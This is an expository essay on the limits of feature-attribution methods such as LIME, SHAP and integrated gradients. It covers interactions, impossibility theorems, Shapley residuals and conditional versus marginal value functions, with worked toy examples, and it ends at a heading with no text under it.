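# Whether Feature Attributions Are Sufficient Explanations of Model Predictions

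## What a feature attribution says and what a complete explanation would need

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, such as that a patient has influenza, an attribution method gives each of the model's inputs a score for its part in the result. Engineers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and a doctor may see them beside a suggested diagnosis. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, when neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees had become too complicated for anyone to find the reasons for an output by inspecting the model. How much the scores explain is still disputed, because a prediction can also depend on variables that get a low score or are not among the scored inputs.

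Formally, the model is a function f that takes inputs x1, …, xn and returns a number, such as a probability. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of n numbers, each the contribution of one input to f(x) relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For an image classifier it is often a black image, and some methods use an average over many reference inputs instead. They argue for a baseline because people who blame an event on something compare that event with what would have happened otherwise. Such an attribution is local, meaning that it applies only to the input x. Any variable outside the cited features that also affects the output is a context variable.

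### How three methods arrive at their scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum that a person can read. LIME divides the input into recognisable pieces, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It removes random subsets of the pieces, by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on each altered copy. Then it fits a linear function g to the results by minimising L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where f is the model, L is the squared error between g and f, πx gives more weight to copies closer to the original input x, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of pieces in g small. The coefficients of g are the scores. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache get positive scores and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one.

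Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them popular for machine learning under the name SHAP. The method needs a value function v(S), a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are known. One starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in v at the moment of its arrival. Because the credit depends on the order of arrival, the Shapley value averages over all orders:

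φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and the factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. A model usually cannot run with inputs missing, so computing v(S) requires filling in the missing values from some distribution, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

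Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, works with slopes. The slope of f at the input x alone can mislead. Suppose that f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, though the output is plainly higher than at the baseline x′ = 0. The method therefore walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes on the way:

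IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the flat example the result is 1, which is correct. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. Sundararajan and colleagues presented the method as the only one of its kind with a short list of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of axioms that each identify the method uniquely within a stated class of methods.

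Two careful methods can score the same prediction differently, even on a toy model. Suppose a workshop with x1 frames and x2 saddles can finish f = min(x1, x2) bicycles. The baseline is an empty workshop, and the input is one frame and three saddles. Sundararajan and colleagues work out this case, though the bicycle example is added here. Integrated gradients gives the frames a score of 1 and the saddles 0, because frames are the scarcer part all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each ½, because neither part yields a bicycle without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Disagreement is also common on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that sorts these methods by their mathematical assumptions, cites a comparison of six methods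 in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Both answers to the bicycle problem satisfy the completeness axiom, the requirement that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

φ1 + … + φn = f(x) − f(x′)

Shapley values satisfy the completeness axiom because, whatever order the features are added in, the successive changes in output sum to the total change (with v of the empty set as the baseline output). Integrated gradients satisfies it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. LIME, with its original weights, does not guarantee it. The axiom fixes only the sum of the attributions, which depends on the baseline, and leaves open how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey take f = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), it returns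 (0, 1) because x1 has not changed, although the output would be zero if x1 were zero. An attribution can satisfy completeness and still leave out most of what a person would want to know.

### Causes, interventions and confounders

Judging whether an explanation has left out a cause requires an exact definition of a cause. Most work on this subject uses the definition developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is based on structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine the value of each from other variables and from outside factors. For example, a house might be in a place where half the days are cold and half are mild. On cold days, four coats hang in the hall and the boiler burns 12 cubic metres of gas. On mild days, there is one coat and the boiler burns 3 cubic metres. In the model, one equation determines the number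 of coats from the weather, another determines the amount of gas from the weather, and no equation connects coats and gas.

An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Carrying coats to the attic until one remains in the hall is the intervention do(coats = 1). It doesn't affect the boiler, so average gas use stays at 7.5 cubic metres, halfway between 12 and 3, as it would under do(coats = 4). But a visitor who only observes one coat in the hall should expect 3 cubic metres, because the single coat is a sign of mild weather. The weather is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. The average causal effect of coats on gas use is the difference between average gas use under the two interventions, which is zero.

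In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) adopt an account of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward that fits attribution methods. On this account, X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. By this standard, a complete explanation of one prediction would name the values that made the difference, the alternative they are compared with, and the conditions required for them to make that difference. An attribution supplies the values and, through the baseline, an alternative, but it cannot state the conditions. Shapley values average over all the sets of features that might already be known, and integrated gradients averages along a path, so each method gives one number per input, regardless of the conditions its effect depends on.

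### Why a model's inputs are trivially causes of its output

Suppose a program trained on the house's records learns to forecast gas use as three times the number of coats. On a cold day the resident types in 4 and gets 12. If she types in 1, the forecast drops to 3, but the boiler still burns 12. The number of coats is a cause of the forecast but has no effect on how much gas the boiler burns.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the two matters by giving each feature two variables, the true property of the object and the number entered into the algorithm. The entered number causes the output because f computes the output only from its inputs. The weather can affect the forecast only through the coats that the resident enters. An investigator who can set every input therefore doesn't need to worry about hidden common causes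 or know how the features are related in the world.

Confounding can still enter if the investigator works from records. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat explanation as estimating the causal effect of each input on the output from observed pairs of inputs and outputs. They define a confounder as an input that influences both other inputs and the output, and purely correlational methods will attribute its effect to the wrong feature. Their estimates assume that every confounder has been observed, which nobody can verify in ordinary research but which holds automatically for a deterministic model whose inputs are all recorded. Their other main assumption, that each value of an input has some chance of occurring with each combination of the other inputs, is harder to satisfy because inputs that always move together violate it.

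Confounding therefore enters when a method fills in missing inputs from correlated data or estimates effects from recorded data without intervening. It also enters when the explanation cites something other than the raw inputs, and when a reader draws conclusions about the world from the model's output.

### Three routes by which context variables matter

**Interaction.** The effect of the cited input may depend on another input. In the bicycle workshop, integrated gradients gives the saddles a score of zero, but removing all three saddles lowers the output from 1 to 0. The frame affects the output only if there is at least one saddle. A reader cannot learn this from the scores (1, 0), even though they are calculated correctly and there is no confounder.

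**A common cause of several inputs.** Suppose the gas forecast has a second input, the number of scarves in the hall, which the program ignores, so the forecast is still three times the number of coats. The numbers of coats and scarves rise and fall together because both depend on the weather. If the value function v(S) fills in a missing number of coats with the number usual on days with that many scarves, this correlation in the data will give the scarves part of the credit, even though changing the number of scarves never changes the forecast. Janzing and colleagues prove the point with two binary inputs that are always equal.

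People rarely want an explanation in single pixels, so many methods use larger units, such as patches, concepts like "fluid around the lung", or internal components of a network. These units may not cover everything that influences the output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of patches can't explain this label because every patch has the tint.

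When an explanation is stated in concepts, a true confounder becomes possible. Suppose that hospitals scan their sickest patients in bed with a machine that produces blurrier images, and that a network trained to detect pneumonia responds to the blur. Severe illness leads to both the blur and the fluid around the lung. If the list of concepts includes fluid but omits image quality, fluid will correlate with the output without causing it. Sani and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They use a causal discovery algorithm to draw a graph over the concepts and the prediction. A single-headed arrow marks a concept as a cause, a double-headed arrow marks an unmeasured common cause, and a third kind of edge leaves the relationship undetermined. They acknowledge that the graph is a coarse approximation, since the network computes its output from pixels. Explanations that cite internal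 components raise a similar difficulty, because the cited component may share its function with others that the explanation omits.

### The label, the score and the fact

"Why did the model predict this?" can be a question about a label or about a number. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.5. Starting from a baseline of 0, the model adds 0.6 for missed payments and 0.3 for a short work history, so an applicant with both scores 0.9. The short work history accounts for a third of the score but doesn't affect the label, because the applicant would still score 0.6 without it. The missed payments are sufficient for the refusal, in one of several senses of that word. Sundararajan and colleagues find completeness clearly desirable when the score itself matters and not only the top label, as in setting an insurance premium. The two questions differ further when there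 are more than two classes, since an attribution normally concerns the score of a single class, and the label depends on which class scores highest.

Explaining the fact in the world is a separate question, and causation may even run in the opposite direction. In the flu example, sneezing raises the model's output, but the flu causes the patient's sneezing. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they say that Y means the system's output, not a property of the external world. Someone who wants to know why the patient is ill, or what to do about it, needs a causal model of the disease, which the attribution does not provide.

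### What readers add to an attribution

People do more with an explanation than read its scores. Drawing on psychological research, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people explain the behaviour of machines the way they explain one another's. Such explanations have several parts. In the paper's example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and a hidden bump then throws it off the road and into a wall. The sign and the debris are causes of the car's representation of the world, which here is the misread speed limit. The bump is an external cause, which affected the outcome but not the representation. People also compare the event with a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

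A feature attribution shows which parts of the input caused the model's representation, but not what that representation is. For text, it usually omits the contrast case as well. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a model classes as positive, with the word "Mexican" marked as important. One reader may suppose that the model is reacting to a nationality and would treat "Indian" differently. Another may suppose that it is reacting to a type of food, with "fish" as the alternative. The two readers will expect different behaviour on the next review, and at least one of them may be wrong. This analysis relies on constructed cases and an imagined reader, so it shows where misunderstanding can arise but not how often it does. Even perfectly accurate scores would not prevent this misunderstanding, because they would still omit the representation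 and, usually, the contrast case.

Many of the additions are causal. Sarpong and Commey list three statements that have appeared in published applied work and that, in their view, no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions:

- that a feature caused the prediction;
- that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score;
- that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

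Even for the simplest model, a feature's score can differ from the effect of raising that feature by one unit. In the gas forecast, with a baseline of one coat and an input of four, the coats get a score of 9, but a fifth coat would add only 3. The score measures the total effect of going from one coat to four, not the effect of each coat. A feature can also get a high score without affecting the real outcome. In the same house, coats get the entire score but have nothing to do with how much gas the boiler burns.

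The claim that a feature caused the prediction is more defensible than the survey suggests. Janzing and colleagues have shown how to make sense of it as a claim about the model alone, and Sarpong and Commey themselves describe one common value function, which replaces absent features with reference values, as corresponding to an intervention. Under that function, a non-zero Shapley value establishes that f depends on the feature, meaning that changing the feature changes the output for at least some values of the other inputs. It does not establish that changing the feature would have changed the output with the other inputs at their actual values, or that the feature was the only cause. Under a value function that follows the correlations in the data, a non-zero value does not reliably establish even dependence, as the scarves example shows. A score of zero does not prove irrelevance either,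 since integrated gradients gives zero to saddles even though the workshop needs them to finish any bicycle.

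## Interacting inputs: why scores that add up do not settle what the model does

In the bicycle workshop, integrated gradients gives the saddles a score of zero while Shapley values give them half, so the trouble might seem to lie in the choice of method. A slightly larger model shows that Shapley values lose the same kind of information. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use it as an example of a prediction for which no single input is sufficient. Each of its three inputs is 0 or 1:

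f = 1 if 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 ≥ 0.5, otherwise f = 0

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the sum is 0.6 and the output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0.

### Two models with the same scores

Let v(S) be the output when the features in S equal 1 and the others equal their baseline of 0. The last column of the table gives the output of a second model, g = (2/3)x1 + (1/6)x2 + (1/6)x3.

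| Features in S | Weighted sum | v(S) for f | v(S) for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| x2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x1, x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 5/6 |
| x1, x3 | 0.5 | 1 | 5/6 |
| x2, x3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The three features can be added in six orders, and in each order exactly one feature switches f from 0 to 1. That feature is x1 in the four orders where x2 or x3 comes before it. It is x2 only in the order (x1, x2, x3) and x3 only in the order (x1, x3, x2). The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1, as the completeness axiom requires.

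The second model, g, gets the same three scores because each feature in a weighted sum adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. Yet x1 alone gives an output of 2/3 in g and 0 in f. In f, x1 with either of the other features is enough for an output of 1, whereas g reaches 1 only with all three. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell which model produced them.

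The loss of information grows quickly with the number of inputs. Once the baseline output is fixed, a value function on three features has seven numbers, which the attribution reduces to three. With twenty features, it reduces 1,048,575 numbers to twenty. Since the Shapley formula only takes weighted sums of these numbers, any given list of scores can come from many different value functions.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes an example about beetles that has the same structure as f. A species grows long wings when it lives at certain temperatures and carries either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature corresponds to x1 and the mutations to x2 and x3. The philosopher Peter Lipton considers the temperature the better explanation, because the long wings require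 it but do not require either mutation in particular. Shapley values also rank the temperature first, but nobody could work out from the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 that the temperature is indispensable and that either mutation can stand in for the other.

### Inputs that matter only together

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, consider an even simpler model, in which changing either input always changes the output, but neither input has an effect on average. The output is w1·w2, where w1 and w2 are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1, so the output is 1. The average output is 0, and it stays 0 if we know only that w1 = 1, because w2 is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. The same is true if we know only that w2 = 1. The average output rises to 1 only when we know both values, so each input has a Shapley value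 of ½.

The additive model ½w1 + ½w2 has the same scores. But changing w1 to −1 lowers the additive model's output from 1 to 0 and the product model's from 1 to −1. The score of w1 = 1 in the product model also depends on w2. If w2 is −1, the output is −1 and w1 gets −½ instead of ½. Gao and Zhao point out that if w2 is missing from the data, an analyst will probably conclude that w1 explains nothing, because w1 and the output are statistically independent.

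Two older measures from the study of variance, the lower and upper Sobol indices, show the problem. An input's lower index is the share of the output's variance that it explains by itself, and its upper index adds the share from every interaction that includes it. For w1 the lower index is 0 and the upper index is 1. The Shapley value, applied to variance, divides each interaction equally among its members and gives w1 a score of ½, which doesn't show the gap between the two indices.

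Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe where Shapley values work and where they fail. In a weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's score is its coefficient times its difference from its average, as most people would expect. In a product of d independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same score, f(x)/d, whatever its size. If the two inputs are 10 and 0.1, each gets ½, even though raising the first by one unit adds 0.1 to the output and raising the second by one adds 10.

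Interactions can also reduce an input's score to zero. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, imagine an admissions rule f = g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and the college admits an applicant if f is above zero. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 gets f = 0 and is refused. A man with the same application gets f = 2 and is admitted. If both variables average zero, the woman's scores for gender and department are both zero, because each input's share of the interaction cancels its separate effect.

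### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the difficulty shown by these constructed examples is general for methods that are linear and satisfy the completeness axiom. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

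The theorems concern a user who wants to know what the output would do if one input moved a short distance from its present value while the others stayed put. She has two hypotheses, for example that the output would rise and that it would fall, and she decides between them from the scores alone. There are two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that she is asking about.
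- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a function made of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this if they use the common ReLU unit, which makes the whole network a piecewise linear function.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a rule by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of a correct answer among all the models that fit one hypothesis, and specificity is its lowest chance among all those that fit the other. They prove that the two cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit (½ + ½), as does always giving the same answer (1 + 0).

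A model with one input shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a lender awards points for years at the same address, with a baseline of 3 points for zero years. Under one model, the points rise to 4 after four years and then by one a year, so five years earn 5 points and six earn 6. Under another, they rise to 6 after four years and then fall by one a year, so five years again earn 5 points but six earn only 4. An applicant with five years gets an attribution of 5 − 3 = 2 from both models, because the completeness axiom requires a single input's attribution to equal the whole change from the baseline. Yet a sixth year would help her under the first model and harm her under the second. The general proof also keeps the function fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value.

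Conversely, if zero years were worth 0 points in the first model, the applicant's attribution would rise to 5, even though nothing would change for anyone with between four and six years. This example involves no interaction. An attribution therefore loses information in two ways, by averaging over the other inputs and by reducing a whole curve to one difference from the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorems to two common uses of attributions. In recourse, which means advising people how to get a different decision, a positive score for income does not imply that a higher income would raise the output. In the search for spurious features, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. They cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had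 no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorems do not prove that conclusion false. They assume an input that takes many values, so they do not strictly apply to criteria that are either in force or not. But the admissions rule shows that a two-valued input can also score zero and still decide the outcome.

### From the worst case to trained networks

It is strict to require a guarantee to hold for every model in a rich class, and the networks engineers train may be less extreme than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average behavior. They considered a family of very simple one-input models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and proved that under certain conditions the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

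They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the original score predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test of recourse and of spurious features. On some of the tabular datasets, LIME and the plain gradient did much better, which makes sense because both describe the model near the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. The tabular results matter more, because the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature and few people need to know what one pixel does.

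They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model. One can test whether the output responds to an input by trying random values of that input and seeing whether the output changes. The number of runs needed depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. For a single input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such a response with five runs, and no false alarms. For ten inputs at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a chance of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. Direct testing is reliable, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

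### What one can ask of a summary

Supporters of attribution can reply that they never promised more than a summary. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced completeness as a "sanity check" on the accounting, and they acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give this reply a general basis by treating an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as the mean is a statistic of a set of incomes. Very different sets of incomes can share a mean, and the mean does not show how skewed they are. Economists still use it because they know which question it answers. No single statistic answers every question, so on this view Shapley values should not be faulted for failing to predict the effect of a sixth year at the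 same address.

This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make attributions worthless, but it does little to justify the way people use them. Bordt and colleagues themselves argue that attributions, unlike the mean, have no clear interpretation. The methods disagree so often that they cannot all be precise versions of the same idea of importance. A counterfactual explanation, by contrast, answers a definite question by giving a changed input that would have led to a different prediction.

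Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, discuss the suggestion that Shapley values measure a kind of importance other than logical relevance to the prediction. They doubt that the scores could be given any meaning that would not mislead decision-makers. That seems too strong, because a Shapley value has an exact meaning as an average gain, and in an additive model that average is also what a user would want to know. But users of other models seldom have a question that the average answers.

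### Shapley residuals as a warning

If scores are reliable for additive models, it helps to know how far a given model is from additive. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose measuring this with the Shapley residual. For each feature, one lists the gain from adding it to every set of the other features. In an additive model, each feature's gains are all equal. In the threshold model, adding x1 to the empty set, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3} gives gains of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Adding x2 to the empty set, {x1}, {x3} and {x1, x3} gives gains of 0, 1, 0 and 0.

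The sets of features form the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one feature. For each feature, the method looks for a function on the corners that changes by the feature's gain along edges where that feature is added and stays constant along all other edges. An exact match exists only if the feature adds the same amount to every set, so in general the method uses the least-squares fit. The rise of the fitted function from the empty set to the full set is the Shapley value, and the mismatch along the edges is the residual. The additive model g and the threshold model f have identical Shapley values but different residuals. For g, all the residuals are zero. For f, the squared residual is 5/12 for each feature, which is 14% of the sum of squared gains for x1 and 42% for x2 and x3.

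Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues tried the method on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, with the hour at 10 and the light at 320, the tree gives a probability of 0.01, compared with an average of 0.24. If the hour is unknown, learning the light level raises the prediction by 0.16. If the hour is known, it lowers the prediction by 0.24. The Shapley value of the light is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes the light look unimportant, but the analyst can tell from the large residual that it matters.

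One can also compute a residual for a set of features, which helps to locate the interaction. In the model x1 + 2x2x3, with independent inputs that average zero, the residual is zero for x1 and for the pair {x2, x3} but not for x2 or x3 alone, so those two interact only with each other. The residual does not show the form of the interaction or which features would have sufficed. Computing it requires the value of every subset of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. At that size, each residual is a list of between a million and a billion numbers. The method's inventors have not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that users may misread them as they misread Shapley values.

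### Interaction scores and their cost

The other remedy is to give scores to groups of features as well as to single ones. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start from the extra effect of two features together, beyond the sum of their separate effects, when the features in T are already present:

δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

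If the explanation includes no interactions larger than pairs, the score of a single feature is the change in output from adding it to the empty set. The score of a pair is the average of δij(T) over all orders in which the features can be added, where T is the set of features added before both i and j. The single and pair scores still sum to the output minus the baseline output.

In the threshold model, each single feature now scores 0 because none of them changes the output alone. The pairs {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} score 2/3 each, and {x2, x3} scores −1/3. The last score is negative because x2 and x3 are substitutes, so once x1 and one of them are present, adding the other has no effect. The additive model g keeps its single-feature scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and scores 0 for every pair, so these scores distinguish the two models. In the product model, the pair gets all the credit.

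Even so, pair scores do not fully describe f. The features x1 and x2 together yield an output of 1, but the scores for x1, x2 and their pair add up to only 2/3. An exact account also requires a score for the triple. The pairs {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} then score 1, the triple scores −1 and everything else scores zero, which gives f = x1x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3. The pair {x2, x3} now scores zero even though x2 and x3 are substitutes whenever x1 is present, so a reader needs the triple's score to see how they interact.

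Adding interaction scores quickly makes an explanation unmanageable. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and more than 166 million triples, and computing even one pair score exactly means running the model on every subset of the features. Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by looking for interactions only among features with high individual scores. This method would miss the interaction in the admissions rule, where gender and department both score zero. For neural networks, Janizek and Sturmfels (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compute pair scores faster with Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients from single inputs to pairs.

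More recent methods rely on the observation that a few interactions often account for most of a language model's behaviour. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although "fails" is positive only because "never" precedes it. SPEX hides many combinations of words, records the model's outputs, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the few groups of words that explain the changes. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than single-feature scores did. It still needs tens of thousands of model runs for inputs that long, and it depends on the important interactions being few and small. According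 to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), existing interaction estimators are still either slow or inaccurate, and one fast method becomes less accurate as the groups get larger.

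## Correlated inputs and hidden common causes

The inputs of real models are usually correlated. Older applicants tend to have longer work histories, and a hall full of coats tends to be full of scarves. Since v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, computing a Shapley value requires choosing which values the other features take. This choice affects the result when the inputs are correlated, but not when they are independent.

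The conditional method averages over cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal method draws the other features from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here x_S stands for the known values and R for the remaining features. Suppose a lender wants to explain the prediction for an applicant aged 19, and S contains only the age. The conditional method averages the model's output over applicants aged 19. The marginal method takes applicants of every age, changes only their age to 19, and averages the outputs. Some of these altered applicants have thirty years of work experience at age 19.

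Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula, but their software computed the marginal one as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal formula is the correct one. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

### Why the marginal method amounts to an intervention

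Their argument starts from a diagram in which a hidden variable Z affects every input, and the inputs affect the output Y:

Z → (X1, X2, X3) → Y

Someone who observes that X1 = x1 learns something about Z, and through Z about X2 and X3. The expected output after this observation mixes the effect of X1 with the effects of the inputs that usually accompany it:

E[Y | X1 = x1] = ∫ f(x1, x2, x3) p(x2, x3 | x1) dx2 dx3

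The intervention do(X1 = x1) removes the arrow from Z to X1. The value x1 no longer carries any information about Z, so X2 and X3 keep their usual distribution. Pearl's backdoor criterion shows how to calculate the result without observing Z. A backdoor path is a path from X1 to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X1, such as X1 ← Z → X2 → Y. Every backdoor path in the diagram passes through X2 or X3, so one can hold these two fixed and then average over their values:

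E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] p(x2, x3) dx2 dx3

The model computes Y from its three inputs, so E[Y | x1, x2, x3] is f(x1, x2, x3). The right-hand side is then the marginal formula for S = {1}, and the same reasoning works for any S. The intervention breaks the link between the inputs in S and the rest, but X2 and X3 stay linked to each other, so their values must come from the same case in the data.

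The derivation concerns only the program's input values, so it requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

### A score for an input that the model ignores

The gas forecast shows the difference in numbers. Let x1 be 1 on days with four coats in the hall and 0 on days with one coat, and let x2 be 1 on days with many scarves and 0 on days with few. Half the days are cold and half are mild, so (1, 1) and (0, 0) are equally common and no other combination occurs. The program forecasts high gas use whenever there are four coats, so f = x1. Janzing and colleagues work out this function and distribution, without the household. For a cold day, (1, 1), the two methods give:

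| Features in S | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | ½ |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

The methods disagree only when the scarves alone are known. Days with many scarves always have four coats, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal method sets the scarves to "many" on every day and leaves the coats as they were, which gives an average of ½. Under the conditional method, adding the scarves first raises the average by ½ and adding them second doesn't change it, so their Shapley value is ¼. The coats also get ¼. The marginal method gives the scarves 0 and the coats ½.

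A score of ¼ for an unused input does not violate the Shapley property that a player who never contributes gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this property applies to v, not f. The conditional v changes when the scarves become known, even though the program never uses them.

The correlation need not be perfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a weighted sum β1X1 + β2X2 of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal score of X1 is β1x1. The conditional score is

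φ1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

If the model ignores X1, then β1 = 0 and the conditional score is still (ρ/2)β2x1.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the methods. In one test, they picked four measurements at random from a dataset of smartphone movements, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from its average, and the marginal scores came closer to this product. The test cannot settle the dispute, because in a linear model this product is the marginal Shapley value.

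### Inputs that never occur

To find v for the scarves alone, the marginal method runs the program on a day with many scarves and one coat, a combination that never occurs. This is harmless for f = x1. But another program could agree with f on every real day and return 5 for four coats and few scarves. The household's records contain no such day, so they could not have corrected this. On a cold day this program forecasts 1, as before, but the marginal scores are now 1½ for the coats and −1 for the scarves. The conditional scores remain ¼ and ¼, because they depend only on outputs for inputs that occur.

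Because of that stability, conditional scores cannot show whether a program uses the coats or the scarves. The programs f = x1 and f = x2 also agree on every real day, so they too get conditional scores of ¼ and ¼. Marginal scores do show which input the program uses, but only because they depend on its behaviour on days that never happen.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe an engineer who, during ordinary data preparation, adds a third feature, x3 = x1·x2, to help the model. The marginal method then has to evaluate the model on inputs where x3 is not the product of x1 and x2, which never occur in the training data. In Rozenfeld's example, the features are age and possession of a driving licence, and the method has to evaluate the model on licence holders under 16.

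People can also exploit this weakness to deceive. Kumar and colleagues describe models, built by other researchers, that discriminate illegally against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP's sampling algorithm generates, so the explanations made them look fair.

Rozenfeld attributes these difficulties to sparse data or poor extrapolation, which are practical problems that engineers can at least partly remedy. How much they matter depends on the reader. A wild output for an impossible input is a fault to a tester, since someone may enter a wrong number, but it is noise in the explanation to an applicant who asks about an ordinary decision.

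### When indirect influence is the question

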